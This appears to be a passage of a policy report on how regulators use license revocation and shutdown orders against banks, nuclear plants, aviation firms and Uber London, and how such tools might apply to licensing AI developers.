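HSBC allowed drug cartels to launder more than $881 million. In 2012 it paid $1.9 billion and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge and drop it if the company meets certain terms. U.S. Bancorp, the parent of U.S. Bank, signed a similar agreement in 2018 over failures involving the payday lender Scott Tucker. Neither agreement produced the conviction that section 93(d) requires.

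Daniel Stipano, who worked on money-laundering rules and enforcement at the Comptroller's office for 30 years, told American Banker that a hearing for "a bank of any consequence" would cause disruption beyond the bank and might affect the financial system. "It never really comes to this," he said. David Weber, a former enforcement official at the same office, called the record "kind of outrageous" and blamed officials' fear of putting people out of work. They disagree about whether regulators are right, but give similar explanations for why banks keep their charters.

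### The TD Bank plea

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States and a subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, came closer to revocation than the other three. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, and five of the bank's employees helped one of them.

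On October 10, 2024, the bank pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to run an inadequate program against money laundering, file inaccurate reports of cash transactions, and launder money. Its American holding company pleaded guilty to running the inadequate program and failing to file accurate reports. Between them, the two companies admitted to almost everything that section 93(d) covers, but neither plea could start a charter hearing. The bank was convicted under the general conspiracy law, which section 93(d) does not list. The holding company was convicted of crimes on the section's optional list, but it has no national bank charter to revoke.

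Section 1956, the money-laundering law, has its own conspiracy offense. If prosecutors had charged the bank with the same agreement under that section, the Comptroller would have had to schedule a hearing.

In an October 30 letter to the Attorney General, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the settlement seemed "carefully crafted" to let bank regulators avoid the penalty Congress intended (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024). She pointed out that all the violations took place inside the bank, and called it "frankly ridiculous" to charge the bank with conspiring to fail at its own duties. She approved of the Comptroller's limit on the bank's assets, but asked whether the Justice Department had consulted him about the charges and what he had advised.

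The U.S. Department of Justice replied on December 12 that no bank of TD's size had ever before pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, and that no US-chartered bank had ever pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy. TD was paying the largest penalty ever imposed under the Act, and regulatory penalties brought the total to about $3.09 billion. The bank also had to accept an independent monitor. In choosing charges, prosecutors must weigh eleven factors, including "collateral consequences," meaning harm to the public and to employees, shareholders and others who did nothing wrong. The Department had consulted the Comptroller, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and Canada's bank supervisor. It described such consultation as especially important when the target is a bank whose failure could damage the world's financial system.

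Warren's accusation is plausible, but the Department neither admitted nor denied it in its reply. The Department confirmed that prosecutors had talked to the Comptroller and had to consider harm to bystanders. It did not say whether the charter hearing was one of the harms they had in mind, or what the Comptroller told them. Nor did it explain why the bank faced a conspiracy charge while its parent faced the direct ones. One possible reason is that the settlement used, for the first time, a penalty of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks a proper program, and the parent's plea presumably supplied the direct violation that the penalty requires. If so, prosecutors could have obtained the same fine by charging the bank with that violation, but this would have allowed the Comptroller to bring a charter case.

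The four cases change how the threat should be modeled. For a bank, p is the chance that prosecutors charge a crime on the list, multiplied by the chance that they win a conviction and the chance that the Comptroller then ends the charter. If these chances are, to invent some numbers, 10%, 90% and 10%, then p is 0.9%, well above the 0.25% threshold in the earlier example. If the chance of the right charge falls to 2%, p falls to 0.18% and the threat no longer works, even though the Comptroller is just as willing to act. Prosecutors have most often decided the matter, and they do not supervise banks or have a duty to protect the examiners' authority.

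### Aircraft makers and small aviation firms

The FAA publishes quarterly lists of closed enforcement cases on its *Enforcement Reports* page, which runs to the first quarter of 2026. The lists cover cases in which the agency fined a certificate holder or suspended or revoked its certificate. Because the cases are closed, a revocation under appeal may be missing for a while. The key to the lists has separate codes for aircraft production and component production, so they can include a manufacturer that lost its certificate.

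According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a production certificate has no fixed term and normally lasts until the holder surrenders it or the agency suspends or revokes it. Aircraft makers never have to apply for renewal, so the FAA cannot end a certificate by declining to renew it. It would have to suspend or revoke the certificate of a working factory, and there appears to be no record of it doing so to a large maker.

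The closest manufacturing case is much smaller. Around the end of 2015, the FAA ordered Ameri-King, a maker of emergency locator transmitters, cooling fans and other equipment, to stop making and selling most of its products. AVweb's *FAA To Ameri-King* reported that the company had distributed parts that did not match their approved designs. The order ended the company's approvals to make parts, which are separate from the certificate that an aircraft maker holds. Aircraft owners were advised to remove the parts, a remedy that would be hard to apply to a whole aircraft.

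Revocations of repair stations and small air carriers are easy to find. The FAA's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* lists Maritime Air Charters in the second quarter of 2013 and Aircraft Transport and Training Services in the second quarter of 2023. In a 2022 edition, the FAA waived a $131,400 fine against the repair station Aerospace Precision and, two days later, closed a second case by revoking the firm's certificate. The report does not include a reason for the waiver, but a small firm without a certificate may be unable to pay.

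Press releases give more detail about the conduct involved. In 2019 the FAA revoked the certificate of Tandem Aviation in Florida, alleging that it had skipped a 28-hour test on part of a braking system and falsified the records (FAA 2019). In February 2026 it revoked the certificate of StarFlite Aviation, a Houston charter operator whose managers had allegedly invented training records for at least ten pilots over five years (FAA 2026). A week earlier it had proposed a fine of $2,839,900, but no revocation, for PEMCO World Air Services, a Florida repair station that had allegedly used expired glues, paints and other products on five Frontier Airlines aircraft (FAA 2026). StarFlite and PEMCO both allegedly acted knowingly, but using expired products is less serious than inventing pilot training records, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of size.

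Some of these revocations were also temporary or limited to one site. In March 2024 the FAA (2024) issued an emergency order revoking the certificate of Santa Monica Propeller Service in California, which had allegedly certified that it had replaced propeller parts when it had not. Under a later settlement the agency changed the revocation to a suspension, and in June 2026, after reinspecting the firm, the FAA (2026) returned the certificate. A count of revocation orders would include this case, although the firm lost its certificate for only a little over two years. The agency also revoked the certificate of one Sensenich Propeller Service repair station in Connecticut, but according to AVweb's *FAA Revokes Certificate Of Sensenich Repair Station*, this did not affect the company's other facilities.

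### Why small firms lose their licenses more often

In nuclear and aviation regulation, the firms that lose licenses are small. Banking fits this pattern less well, because by autumn 2024 nobody had used the 1992 law against a bank of any size. Small banks do lose their independence, but usually because they become insolvent, not as a penalty.

In the other two regimes, part of the contrast between small and large licensees arises because the United States has many small ones and few large ones. Power reactors have accumulated roughly 3,000 reactor-years since 1996. If the NRC revoked reactor licenses at a rate of one in 1,000 per year, it would have revoked about three by now, and the chance of its revoking none would have been only 5%. The rate is therefore probably below one in 1,000. Small firms could still face about the same rate if there are enough of them to produce a revocation order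 every year or so. The record for large aircraft makers is even less informative because there are so few of them. With five makers and the same rate, the FAA would revoke one certificate every 200 years on average.

The kind of violation also affects whether a regulator revokes. Many of the small aviation firms lost their certificates after the FAA accused managers, or the company itself, of falsifying records. When the owner of a propeller shop signs false certificates, the agency has nobody else in the firm to trust, but a large company can dismiss the culprit and keep operating. In 2024 the NRC found that a senior radiation protection technician at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia had falsified radiation surveys. According to its enforcement report for that year, the agency sent the operator, Southern Nuclear, a notice of violation without a fine. The operator's managers had not falsified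 the surveys themselves, and revoking the license of a two-reactor plant over one technician would have been out of proportion.

The remaining explanation, which officials give for banks, is that closing a large firm hurts too many people. It probably explains much of the pattern in the other regimes too, but the cases above cannot separate it from other causes. A fair test would compare large and small firms that committed the same violation with managers equally involved. The FAA's lists record little more than the firm, the general type of case and the penalty, but the case reports behind them would have the necessary detail.

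### What a record of no revocations can prove

Even if regulators have never revoked a large firm's license as a penalty, that record alone cannot show whether managers fear the threat or ignore it. The same is true of the record of the Australian agencies that hardly ever used their great powers.

Estimating p means dividing the number of revocations that followed refusals by the number of refusals. Few large firms seem ever to have refused inspectors outright, so there are no revocations to count and almost no refusals. The 3,000 reactor-years do not help, because operators let the inspectors in during nearly all of them. Even if refusals were common, it would take about 1,200 in a row without a revocation to be 95% confident that p was below the 0.25% threshold in the earlier example.

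The money-laundering cases may provide better evidence. If the 1992 law frightened bankers, they should have taken care to avoid the crimes it covers. It did not deter TD's executives, who ran a deficient anti-money-laundering program for almost a decade, beginning soon after the HSBC settlement had shown that a very large bank could admit to serious failures and keep its charter. The law may still have influenced the settlement talks. A bank determined to avoid a charter hearing might accept a felony conviction, a monitor and a record fine in exchange for a conspiracy charge. In that case, the threat would have helped prosecutors punish the bank without having prevented the crime. Drafts of the plea agreement would show whether the two sides bargained over the charter.

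The Comptroller's advice to prosecutors would reveal even more. If he told them that he would not end TD's charter whatever a hearing found, or that holding a hearing was too dangerous, then the threat was empty even where the law came closest to applying. If he told them that he was ready to hold one, then the Justice Department was the reluctant party, and a different Attorney General might act differently. Warren asked for this information, but the Department answered only that it had taken the consultations "carefully" into account.

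Share prices are a weaker guide. If a firm is worth $400 billion and investors come to believe there is a 1% chance that it will lose everything, its value should fall by about $4 billion, or 1%. Large companies' shares often move that much in a day for no clear reason. A fall of 0.25%, which would correspond to the threshold in the example, would be too small to distinguish from ordinary price changes. Share prices could reveal a serious fear of revocation, but they could not rule out a smaller fear that might be enough to make a firm comply.

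The NRC's unpaid-fee orders offer a better test of whether the threat of revocation works, at least for small firms. Each order states a debt and a deadline, and paying the debt cancels the order. The agency could count how many firms paid after receiving an order and how many lost their licenses. A high rate of payment would show that the threat works even when the agency doesn't carry it out, since firms that pay never appear among the revocations. No comparable count exists for reactors, because the NRC would first have to notify the operator of a running plant that it intended to revoke the license.

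## What happens when a regulator tries to revoke: hearings, stays and who runs the service next

To revoke a license, a regulator usually has to win a legal contest, and the firm can often keep operating until it ends. Managers deciding whether to turn inspectors away will want to know how long the contest would last and whether they could still give in before it is over.

### From notice to final decision

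The Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions, sets the general rule. Before withdrawing a license, an agency must notify the holder in writing of the conduct at issue and give it an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance" (5 U.S.C. § 558(c)). The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

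A firm that has shut out inspectors can comply by letting them in. The regulator then gets access, but late, after the firm has had some weeks to tidy up. The firm could do the same again next year. The exception for willful conduct limits this tactic, because lockouts are usually deliberate. The exception is harder to apply to postponed interviews and missing files, since the company can blame them on a clerk and claim its second chance.

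The Atomic Energy Act applies section 558(c) to reactor licenses. *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order, or for Modification, Suspension, or Revocation*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), explains how the NRC proceeds. The agency can begin with a notice of violation, which typically gives the company 20 days to explain itself and describe its corrective steps. To start a revocation, the agency issues an order that lists the alleged violations and the action it proposes. The company then normally has 20 days to admit or deny each allegation under oath and to demand a hearing. If it consents instead, it gives up the right to challenge the order in court.

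Outsiders can also take part, because the Atomic Energy Act requires the Commission to grant a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected" (U.S. Code), which could include a state government or a large customer. Anyone may also ask the NRC to start a revocation, as the Union of Concerned Scientists did over Indian Point, but the rules bar them from asking the Commission to review a refusal (eCFR).

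These rules set deadlines for the first steps but not for the final decision. At Indian Point Unit 1 the process took four months, even though the company did not contest it. The operator of a running plant would presumably contest revocation, making the process much longer. Meanwhile, the NRC could fine it up to $372,240 a day for each continuing violation. At that rate, a year-long violation would cost about $136 million, far less than the $1 billion that access cost the firm in the earlier example.

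When a bank is convicted of money laundering, the Comptroller issues a notice that sets out the legal authority, the reasons and a proposed order, and appoints a presiding officer to hold the hearing. A bank that doesn't answer in time is treated as having agreed to lose its charter. The presiding officer can limit the exchange of evidence to keep the bank from rearguing facts that the conviction settled. After the hearing, according to the eCFR, the Comptroller must weigh the five factors described earlier.

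Four of the five factors concern the bank's own conduct. The fifth, the need of the "local community" for banking services, is narrower than Daniel Stipano's worry about disruption to the financial system. A bank with branches in fifteen states could argue that it serves many local communities, but customers in most of them could use another bank nearby. Read strictly, the factors might favor a small-town bank with no competitors over a very large bank. But the rules do not forbid the Comptroller from considering the wider system, and he is unlikely to ignore it.

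Before revoking an aircraft maker's certificate, the FAA must tell the maker the charges and, except in an emergency, let it answer them. The maker can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency. Under the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, the Board is not bound by the FAA's findings of fact and can replace a revocation with a fine. An appeal automatically stays the order, so the factory can keep working. After the Board rules, either side may go to court.

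### When the regulator will not wait

Each regime has a faster route. The NRC can make an order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation was willful. A company can ask the presiding officer to lift the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The company must produce evidence for that claim, and NRC staff must then persuade the officer that adequate evidence supports the order. The officer cannot stay the order while deciding. Even if the officer rules for the company, the order remains in force until the Commission has considered the matter, so a reactor could stay shut down in the meantime.

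Under an ordinary revocation order, the firm benefits from delay because it can keep earning while it contests the order. An immediately effective order cuts off that income on the first day, so the firm wants a quick decision. But the public also loses the electricity that day, before the regulator has proved its case.

The FAA can likewise declare an emergency, which cancels the automatic stay. The certificate holder then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review that declaration, and the Board has five days to answer. If it finds no emergency, the stay returns. The Board must make its final decision on the appeal within 60 days of its filing. These periods are short for federal litigation, but a firm that loses or settles may be out of business for longer. Santa Monica Propeller Service was without its certificate for more than two years after its emergency order.

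The Comptroller has no emergency procedure for ending a charter. His fast route is the receivership already described for banks that refuse examination.

| | Reactor license | National bank charter | Aircraft production certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the firm operate while it contests revocation? | Usually, unless the order takes effect at once | Yes, until the Comptroller orders termination | Yes during an appeal to the NTSB, unless the FAA declares an emergency |
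| Fast route | Immediately effective order | Receivership | Emergency order |
| Check on the fast route | Motion to a presiding officer, who may not stay the order | 30 days to ask a court to undo it | 48 hours to ask the NTSB, which has 5 days to rule |
| Deadline for a final decision on revocation | None in the rules | None in the rules | 60 days from appeal |

No large American licensee has gone through the full revocation process, so any estimate of its length is a guess. London's transport regulator went through a similar process twice with the same dominant firm.

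### Uber in London

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, may license a company to take minicab bookings only if it is a "fit and proper person". Uber's London company received a five-year license in 2012, and TfL refused to renew it in September 2017. The refusal would have shut down the service if it had stood, as a revocation would, though the two are legally distinct.

*Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018), a note from the barristers at Brick Court Chambers, lists several reasons TfL gave. Uber had misled TfL and the High Court about how it took bookings, and other companies in the group had used software called Greyball to evade regulators and police abroad. A firm accused of deceiving its regulator is in a similar position to one that keeps inspectors out.

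Uber appealed and kept trading, as the law allowed (John Gaunt & Partners' *Uber* (2018)). In the nine months before the hearing, it introduced 24-hour telephone support, limits on drivers' hours and a better system for reporting crimes (ITPro's *Uber granted a 15-month licence to operate in London*). By the hearing, TfL had stopped opposing a license, though it still tested Uber's evidence (Local Government Lawyer's *London cabbies fail in High Court challenge to grant of 15-month licence*). In June 2018 the Chief Magistrate granted a 15-month license with conditions and ordered Uber to pay TfL's legal costs of £425,000 (ITS International's *Uber granted 15-month trial to operate in London* (2018)). Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, described the firm as on probation and claimed that the refusal had forced it to overhaul its operations (Mayor of London, 2018).

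During the probation, a change to Uber's app let unauthorized drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers as if they were the booked driver. Uber eventually traced 24 people and 14,788 trips to this fraud. In September 2019 TfL gave the company only two more months, and on November 25 it refused a new license. The announcement, Transport for London's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper to hold* (2019), also said that Uber had 21 days to appeal and could operate until it had exhausted its appeals. The 20 conditions TfL had set in September stayed in force during that time.

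The second appeal took ten months, and the delay helped Uber because the court considered whether it was fit on the day of the hearing, not whether TfL had been right in November 2019 (Westminster Magistrates' Court, 2020). Uber's lawyers did not argue that TfL had been wrong. Uber used the time to fix what TfL had complained about. The consultants Cognizant had found its control of software changes substandard. Uber then rebuilt the process and hired the accountants KPMG to check it, and TfL's own consultants agreed that it was now adequate. Breaches of the rules fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020.

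TfL's licensing director still thought it was early days because some of Uber's fixes dated only from March 2020. TfL had also learned of new problems, including Uber's slow action against three drivers who had sexually assaulted passengers. The judge nevertheless found Uber fit, writing that the test is "not a test of perfection" (Local Government Lawyer's *Uber and the fit and proper person test*). Uber won an 18-month license (Brick Court Chambers' *Uber secures right to continue operating in London*, 2020). Its 21 conditions were set jointly by Uber and TfL, according to Matthewson's *Court Rules That Uber is Now 'Fit and Proper'* (2020). Despite winning, Uber paid £374,770 toward TfL's costs (Francis Taylor Building's *Uber London Limited v Transport for London*).

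Uber therefore operated under a refusal for about 19 months and never had to stop. Its legal bill was under £1 million, but it also used the time to replace senior managers, submit its software process to outside reviewers and send executives to answer questions in public. One of them, its regional manager, conceded that an internal audit had missed 13 drivers and called it "a disaster", a franker answer than most inspectors get. Uber seems to have believed that it would lose its license if it had not reformed by the hearing.

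It is less clear how much of the reform the refusals caused. Uber's program to eliminate breaches began in February 2019, nine months before the second refusal, but the company then held a short license that was coming up for renewal. Uber London's chair accepted that some changes were reactions to the regulator and that Cognizant's report, which TfL had commissioned, had sped up improvements. She also maintained that the company constantly reviewed its systems anyway.

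Short licenses probably gave the regulator more leverage than the refusals did. A regulator that wants to revoke a license has to start a case, but when a 15-month license runs out, the firm has to apply and prove itself again, and a regulator with doubts can decline. The two sides asked the court to decide whether Uber was fit to hold a license, on what conditions and for how long. The court did not have to consider how London would manage without the service, which had 45,000 drivers according to Auto Express' *Uber will continue operating in London*, because the stay kept it running during the appeal.

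### Would an AI firm have a right to a hearing first?

American agencies might not be able to copy the London arrangement for AI, because the Constitution limits how government may revoke a license. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines those limits for a licensing system that would control the training and release of AI models. Neither federal nor state government may deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which generally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker.

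Due process protects a license only if the holder has what the Supreme Court called "a legitimate claim of entitlement". In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university let it run out, because the contract promised him nothing beyond that year. Mark and Scher infer that AI licenses should lapse unless renewed, since an indefinite license would create an indefinite entitlement. They also want the law to specify when the entitlement begins. Courts are unlikely to find an entitlement before a model exists, but a developer that has spent heavily on the design may claim one.

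Section 558(c) complicates this advice. Under its last sentence, a license for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency has finally decided a timely renewal application. An AI firm that applied on time would have the same kind of protection as Uber, at least until the agency ruled, unless Congress wrote an exception into the AI statute.

Ending a license before its term is harder. *Bell v. Burson* (1971) concerned a Georgia law that suspended uninsured drivers' licenses after an accident unless they posted money to cover possible claims. The Court held that the state must first give a driver a hearing on whether he was likely to be at fault. Mark and Scher conclude that a court may well require the same for an AI developer. Courts decide how much procedure to require using a three-part test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which considers how much the holder stands to lose,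 how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that better safeguards would prevent, and how strong the government's interest is, including its interest in avoiding the burden of those safeguards.

In urgent cases, the Court has allowed officials to seize diseased food, collect taxes and take enemy property in wartime without a full hearing beforehand. Mark and Scher think a court would probably let the government revoke a model's license first and hear the company later, but only if the government had evidence of an impending emergency.

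A refusal to admit inspectors may not supply that evidence, because the regulator cannot point to a dangerous model if its complaint is that it cannot see the model. A better precedent may be *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), which Mark and Scher mention only in a footnote. In that case the Court let a state suspend, without a prior hearing, the licenses of drivers who refused a breath test. Officials can easily tell whether a driver refused and seldom get it wrong, which helps the government under the second part of the test. Whether an AI laboratory refused to admit inspectors is about as easy to establish. The government's case is weaker under the first part, because a driver loses the use of a car for some months while the company might lose its entire business. A court that accepted the analogy for a short suspension could still reject it for revocation.

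Mark and Scher raise two further legal risks. If only one company loses its license, it may claim that the government singled it out for no good reason, so the regulator should document the violations. The Fifth Amendment may also require compensation for money the company has already spent on a model, though they leave that question open.

### Keeping the service running without the firm

A hearing delays the damage that revocation does to the public (C in the earlier model), while a successor that takes over the service can reduce it. In the example, C was $300 billion and the public gain from revoking was $20 billion. If a successor preserved 95% of what the public would otherwise lose, C would fall to $15 billion and revocation would leave the public better off. The break-even point is a little over 93%. The gain might also rise, because the successor would admit the inspectors.

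Banking has the most practiced process for transferring a service to a new operator. When a national bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, normally becomes the receiver. It can sell the business to another bank or move it into a temporary "bridge bank" that it controls. In March 2023 regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, a state-chartered bank with about $209 billion in assets, on a Friday. By Monday its customers could use their accounts at a bridge bank, and First Citizens Bank agreed to buy most of the business about two weeks later. The FDIC initially estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund $20 billion, mostly because of losses at the insolvent bank. A solvent bank taken from its owners as punishment for shutting out examiners would not have those losses, but its depositors might still run.

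For reactors, the arrangement exists only in law. Section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Commission keep a plant running after revocation, and NRC's *Commission order for operation after revocation* (section 50.102 of its rules) repeats the power. The Commission must first consult the federal or state agency with jurisdiction. Operation may continue for as long as the public needs it or until a new license takes effect. Section 186 also permits the Commission to enter and operate a plant before the usual hearings in cases of extreme importance to defense or to public health and safety.

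Neither section specifies who would run the plant. The NRC employs inspectors and engineers but does not run power stations, so it would need another utility, or the existing crew under new managers, to operate the plant. The NRC has never had to arrange this, but if it chose an operator in advance, the public would lose little electricity and C would be small.

The compensation that both sections provide for reduces L, the firm's loss. In the earlier example, a firm that recovered $300 billion of its $400 billion would have a threshold probability of 1% instead of 0.25%. The higher threshold matters little to the regulator if the existence of a successor raises p from almost nothing to one in ten.

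Britain has repeatedly used a successor operator on its railways. Private companies ran passenger trains under regional government contracts called franchises, and the government kept a public company ready to take over when an operator failed. In September 2021 the Department for Transport announced that it would take over Southeastern, which carries commuters between London and southeast England, after finding that the private operator had failed to declare more than £25 million of public money that it should have returned. The franchise was about to end, and the department declined to extend it. A state-owned company began running the trains on October 17, less than three weeks after the announcement, and the department later fined the private operator's owner £23.5 million.

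Passengers had little reason to notice the change, because Southeastern's operator leased its trains and ran them on publicly owned track, and its staff moved to the new company. The government could remove the firm quickly because the firm owned little of what the service needed. An aircraft maker, by contrast, owns its factories, tools and designs, and section 44709 has no provision for anyone else to run them after a revocation.

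### What a successor to an AI firm would need

An AI service would be harder to hand over than a railway franchise but easier than an aircraft factory. The successor would first need the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Weights are computer files, so they are far easier to move than a production line. The successor would also need the software that runs the model for millions of users at once, and the filters and monitoring that catch misuse. A court order could probably secure the files, but the firm would have strong trade-secret claims and might ask for a great deal of compensation.

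Running the model takes many specialized chips. If the firm rents them from a cloud company, the successor could take over the contract, much as the new Southeastern took over leased trains. If the firm owns its data centers, the government would need a power like the one in section 188 to take possession of them and pay for their use.

Staff would be harder to keep than chips. Southeastern's drivers had good reason to stay, since the work was the same and another railway would have been a long commute away. Engineers at a leading AI firm could find work with a rival within days, and no law could make them stay. A receiver can offer retention bonuses, as bank receivers do, and would probably need only the people who run the service. Without the researchers, the model would stop improving and customers would gradually leave. That might be tolerable for a year, which is enough time to find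 a buyer.

The transfer would create a security risk. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the firm's safeguards, and the weights would be easier to steal during a hurried handover to new administrators, while unhappy employees still have passwords. From the first hour, the successor would have to protect the weights at least as well as the firm did. A government department with no experience of running such systems might not manage this.

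Transferring an AI service to a successor also raises a problem that does not arise with banks or trains. If the regulator revoked the license because it feared what an uninspected model could do, a successor running the same model would pose the same danger. The successor could let inspectors in immediately and restrict the service until they finished, or it could return to an older model that inspectors had already examined. Users would lose some quality, and how much that mattered would depend partly on how easily they could switch to a rival.

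Most of this would have to be in place before any dispute. The regulator would need to know where the weights are, which contracts it could take over and which employees are indispensable, and a firm that has locked out inspectors will not share that information. An AI license could require the firm to file a succession plan and keep it current, as American law already requires of the largest banks. A firm that let its plan go out of date would then be in breach well before it refused to let inspectors in.

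## Shutdown orders and conditions for restarting

The NRC has never revoked the operating license of a running reactor as a penalty, but it has used shutdown orders to keep reactors closed for years. These orders last until the agency allows a restart.

On March 13, 1979, the NRC issued orders to the two-reactor Surry plant in Virginia because engineers had calculated the strength of its pipes with a computer program that let some earthquake forces cancel each other out. The pipes might therefore have been weaker than the owner believed. The company had 48 hours to bring Unit 1 to cold shutdown, a state in which the nuclear reaction has stopped and the cooling water is below its boiling point. It then had to explain why it should not have to redo the calculations, make any repairs they called for, and keep the plant closed until it had finished. Because the order took effect at once, the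 reactor had to stay shut until the Commission ordered otherwise, even if the company asked for a hearing.

A shutdown order leaves the regulator with leverage that it would lose by revoking the license. A firm with an idle reactor loses money every day, and the regulator can end that loss by allowing a restart. The license also stays in force with all its duties, so the firm must keep admitting inspectors. A firm that has permanently lost its license has little more to lose by defying the regulator and little to gain by obeying.

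A shutdown can make inspections useful to the firm. For the managers of a running plant, the best result of an inspection is that nothing happens. The managers of a closed plant cannot reopen until inspectors report that it is fit to run, so they have a reason to show inspectors their repairs. In the earlier model, this lowers the cost of access, A, and may even turn it into a gain. The incentive does not help with a firm whose secret is bad enough to keep the plant closed.

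How well the threat works depends on how long managers expect the regulator to keep the plant closed. Suppose an idle plant costs its owner $1 million a day and granting access would cost $100 million (both figures are invented). Managers who expect the regulator to relent after 60 days do better to wait, while those who expect it to hold out for more than 100 days do better to give in on the first day. A long shutdown may also raise electricity prices, but other power stations can usually replace one plant's output, so closing one reactor costs the public much less than closing a large bank.

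### Peach Bottom

In 1987 Philadelphia Electric Company had a poor record at the two reactors it ran at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a review by the audit office of Congress, counted eight notices of violation and $485,000 in fines between 1970 and 1987. In February 1988 Thomas Murley, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, told Maryland's members of Congress that an inspector had seen a reactor operator at the controls in June 1985 with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had been pretending, to fool the inspector. Murley's testimony is in the same file as Gutierrez (1987), *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, a memorandum by an NRC lawyer.

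In March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping on the night shift. It found that they had been doing so for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. At least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at the same time, and on another occasion several operators gathered around a computer to play video games.

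On March 31 the agency issued an immediately effective order giving the company 36 hours to bring one reactor to cold shutdown. The other was already down for refueling. According to *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018), Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director, wrote that the company "knew or should have known" about its operators' behavior. Stello could not find "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, and, without having to show that any equipment was faulty, he concluded that continued operation was an immediate threat to the public.

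The order required the company to describe, while the plant was shut, how it would make its staff follow procedures. Before restarting either reactor, the company had to submit a detailed plan and schedule to the NRC's regional administrator for his approval. It submitted a plan in August 1987, but the NRC found it inadequate because it did not clearly connect the problems with their causes and remedies, or admit that corporate managers had failed. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, told company executives that the plant would not reopen soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

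The company then revised the corporate part of its plan in November 1987, reorganized in January 1988 and replaced the plant's entire chain of operations managers. By March 1989, according to an NRC memorandum filed with Stello (1988), *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, the changes in management reached up to the chief executive, and about half of the new managers had come from outside the company. The company had also replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones, and it now promoted staff for performance instead of seniority.

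The commissioners voted 3 to 0 on April 17, 1989 to lift the order. One commissioner was abroad, and another abstained because he had once served on the company's board. The company still had to complete a technical checklist, with inspectors watching, before it could reach full power. Murley had planned "hold points" during the startup, at which the company would need the agency's permission to continue. Unit 2 stayed shut down until May 22 and Unit 3 until December 11.

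The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* (1989). That figure covers plant modifications, replacement power and the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the NRC's largest, which the agency had proposed in August 1988. The total is 200 times the fine, but it overstates the effect of the order because the company used the idle time to finish improvements it had already begun. The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 individual operators, its first against operators.

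State regulators helped to ensure that the company bore the cost of the shutdown. Utilities normally pass the cost of replacement power on to their customers, who would then have paid for an outage caused by operators sleeping. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) opened an investigation and required the company to prove that it deserved to recover any of this money. The company had already said that it would not charge customers for replacement power during outages caused solely by the NRC's order. The state commission calculated that cost at $5.85 million for April 1987, or about $195,000 a day, but the company disputed the amount. Without the state commission's intervention, customers might have paid much of the cost instead of shareholders.

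Philadelphia Electric had admitted inspectors, but they did not stop the sleeping. Some of them may have been too comfortable at the plant. In May 1987 the company's lawyer told the NRC of a claim that an operator had twice woken an inspector who was asleep in the control room, and of a janitor's complaint that two inspectors had been drinking coffee with operators who had left their panels. The first claim had passed through two people before it reached the lawyer, and the company had an obvious interest in sharing the blame.

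As a result of the shutdown, according to GAO, the NRC began to permit inspections of commercial plants without advance notice to the company. In March 1988 the agency proposed the ban on announcing an inspector's arrival, because some employees had spoiled unannounced visits by warning their colleagues. It added the ban to the access rule that October. The response to one plant's misconduct therefore gave inspectors a better view of every plant, which a fine would probably not have done.

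### Was Peach Bottom the only ordered shutdown?

In 1979 the NRC ordered the shutdown of five reactors that shared a piping error. According to an NRC notice on the error, two were at Surry and the others were Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York and Maine Yankee. *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, is therefore mistaken in calling the Peach Bottom shutdown "the first and only occasion" on which the NRC ordered a nuclear plant to shut down.

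The 1979 orders covered five reactors but stopped at most three that were running, because Beaver Valley's owner had shut its reactor down four days earlier and Surry's Unit 2 was already down for repairs. In the NRC's best-case schedule, Maine Yankee would restart at the end of April and the others between mid-May and early June.

After the accident at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 later that March, the NRC also ordered the undamaged Unit 1 to stay shut, and it did not run again until 1985. In 1983 the commissioners ordered five more reactors to close within 30 days for inspection of cracked cooling pipes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. The claim about Peach Bottom may be correct in a narrower form, since the 1987 order stopped a working plant because of how its staff behaved, whereas the piping orders of 1979 and 1983 concerned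 equipment.

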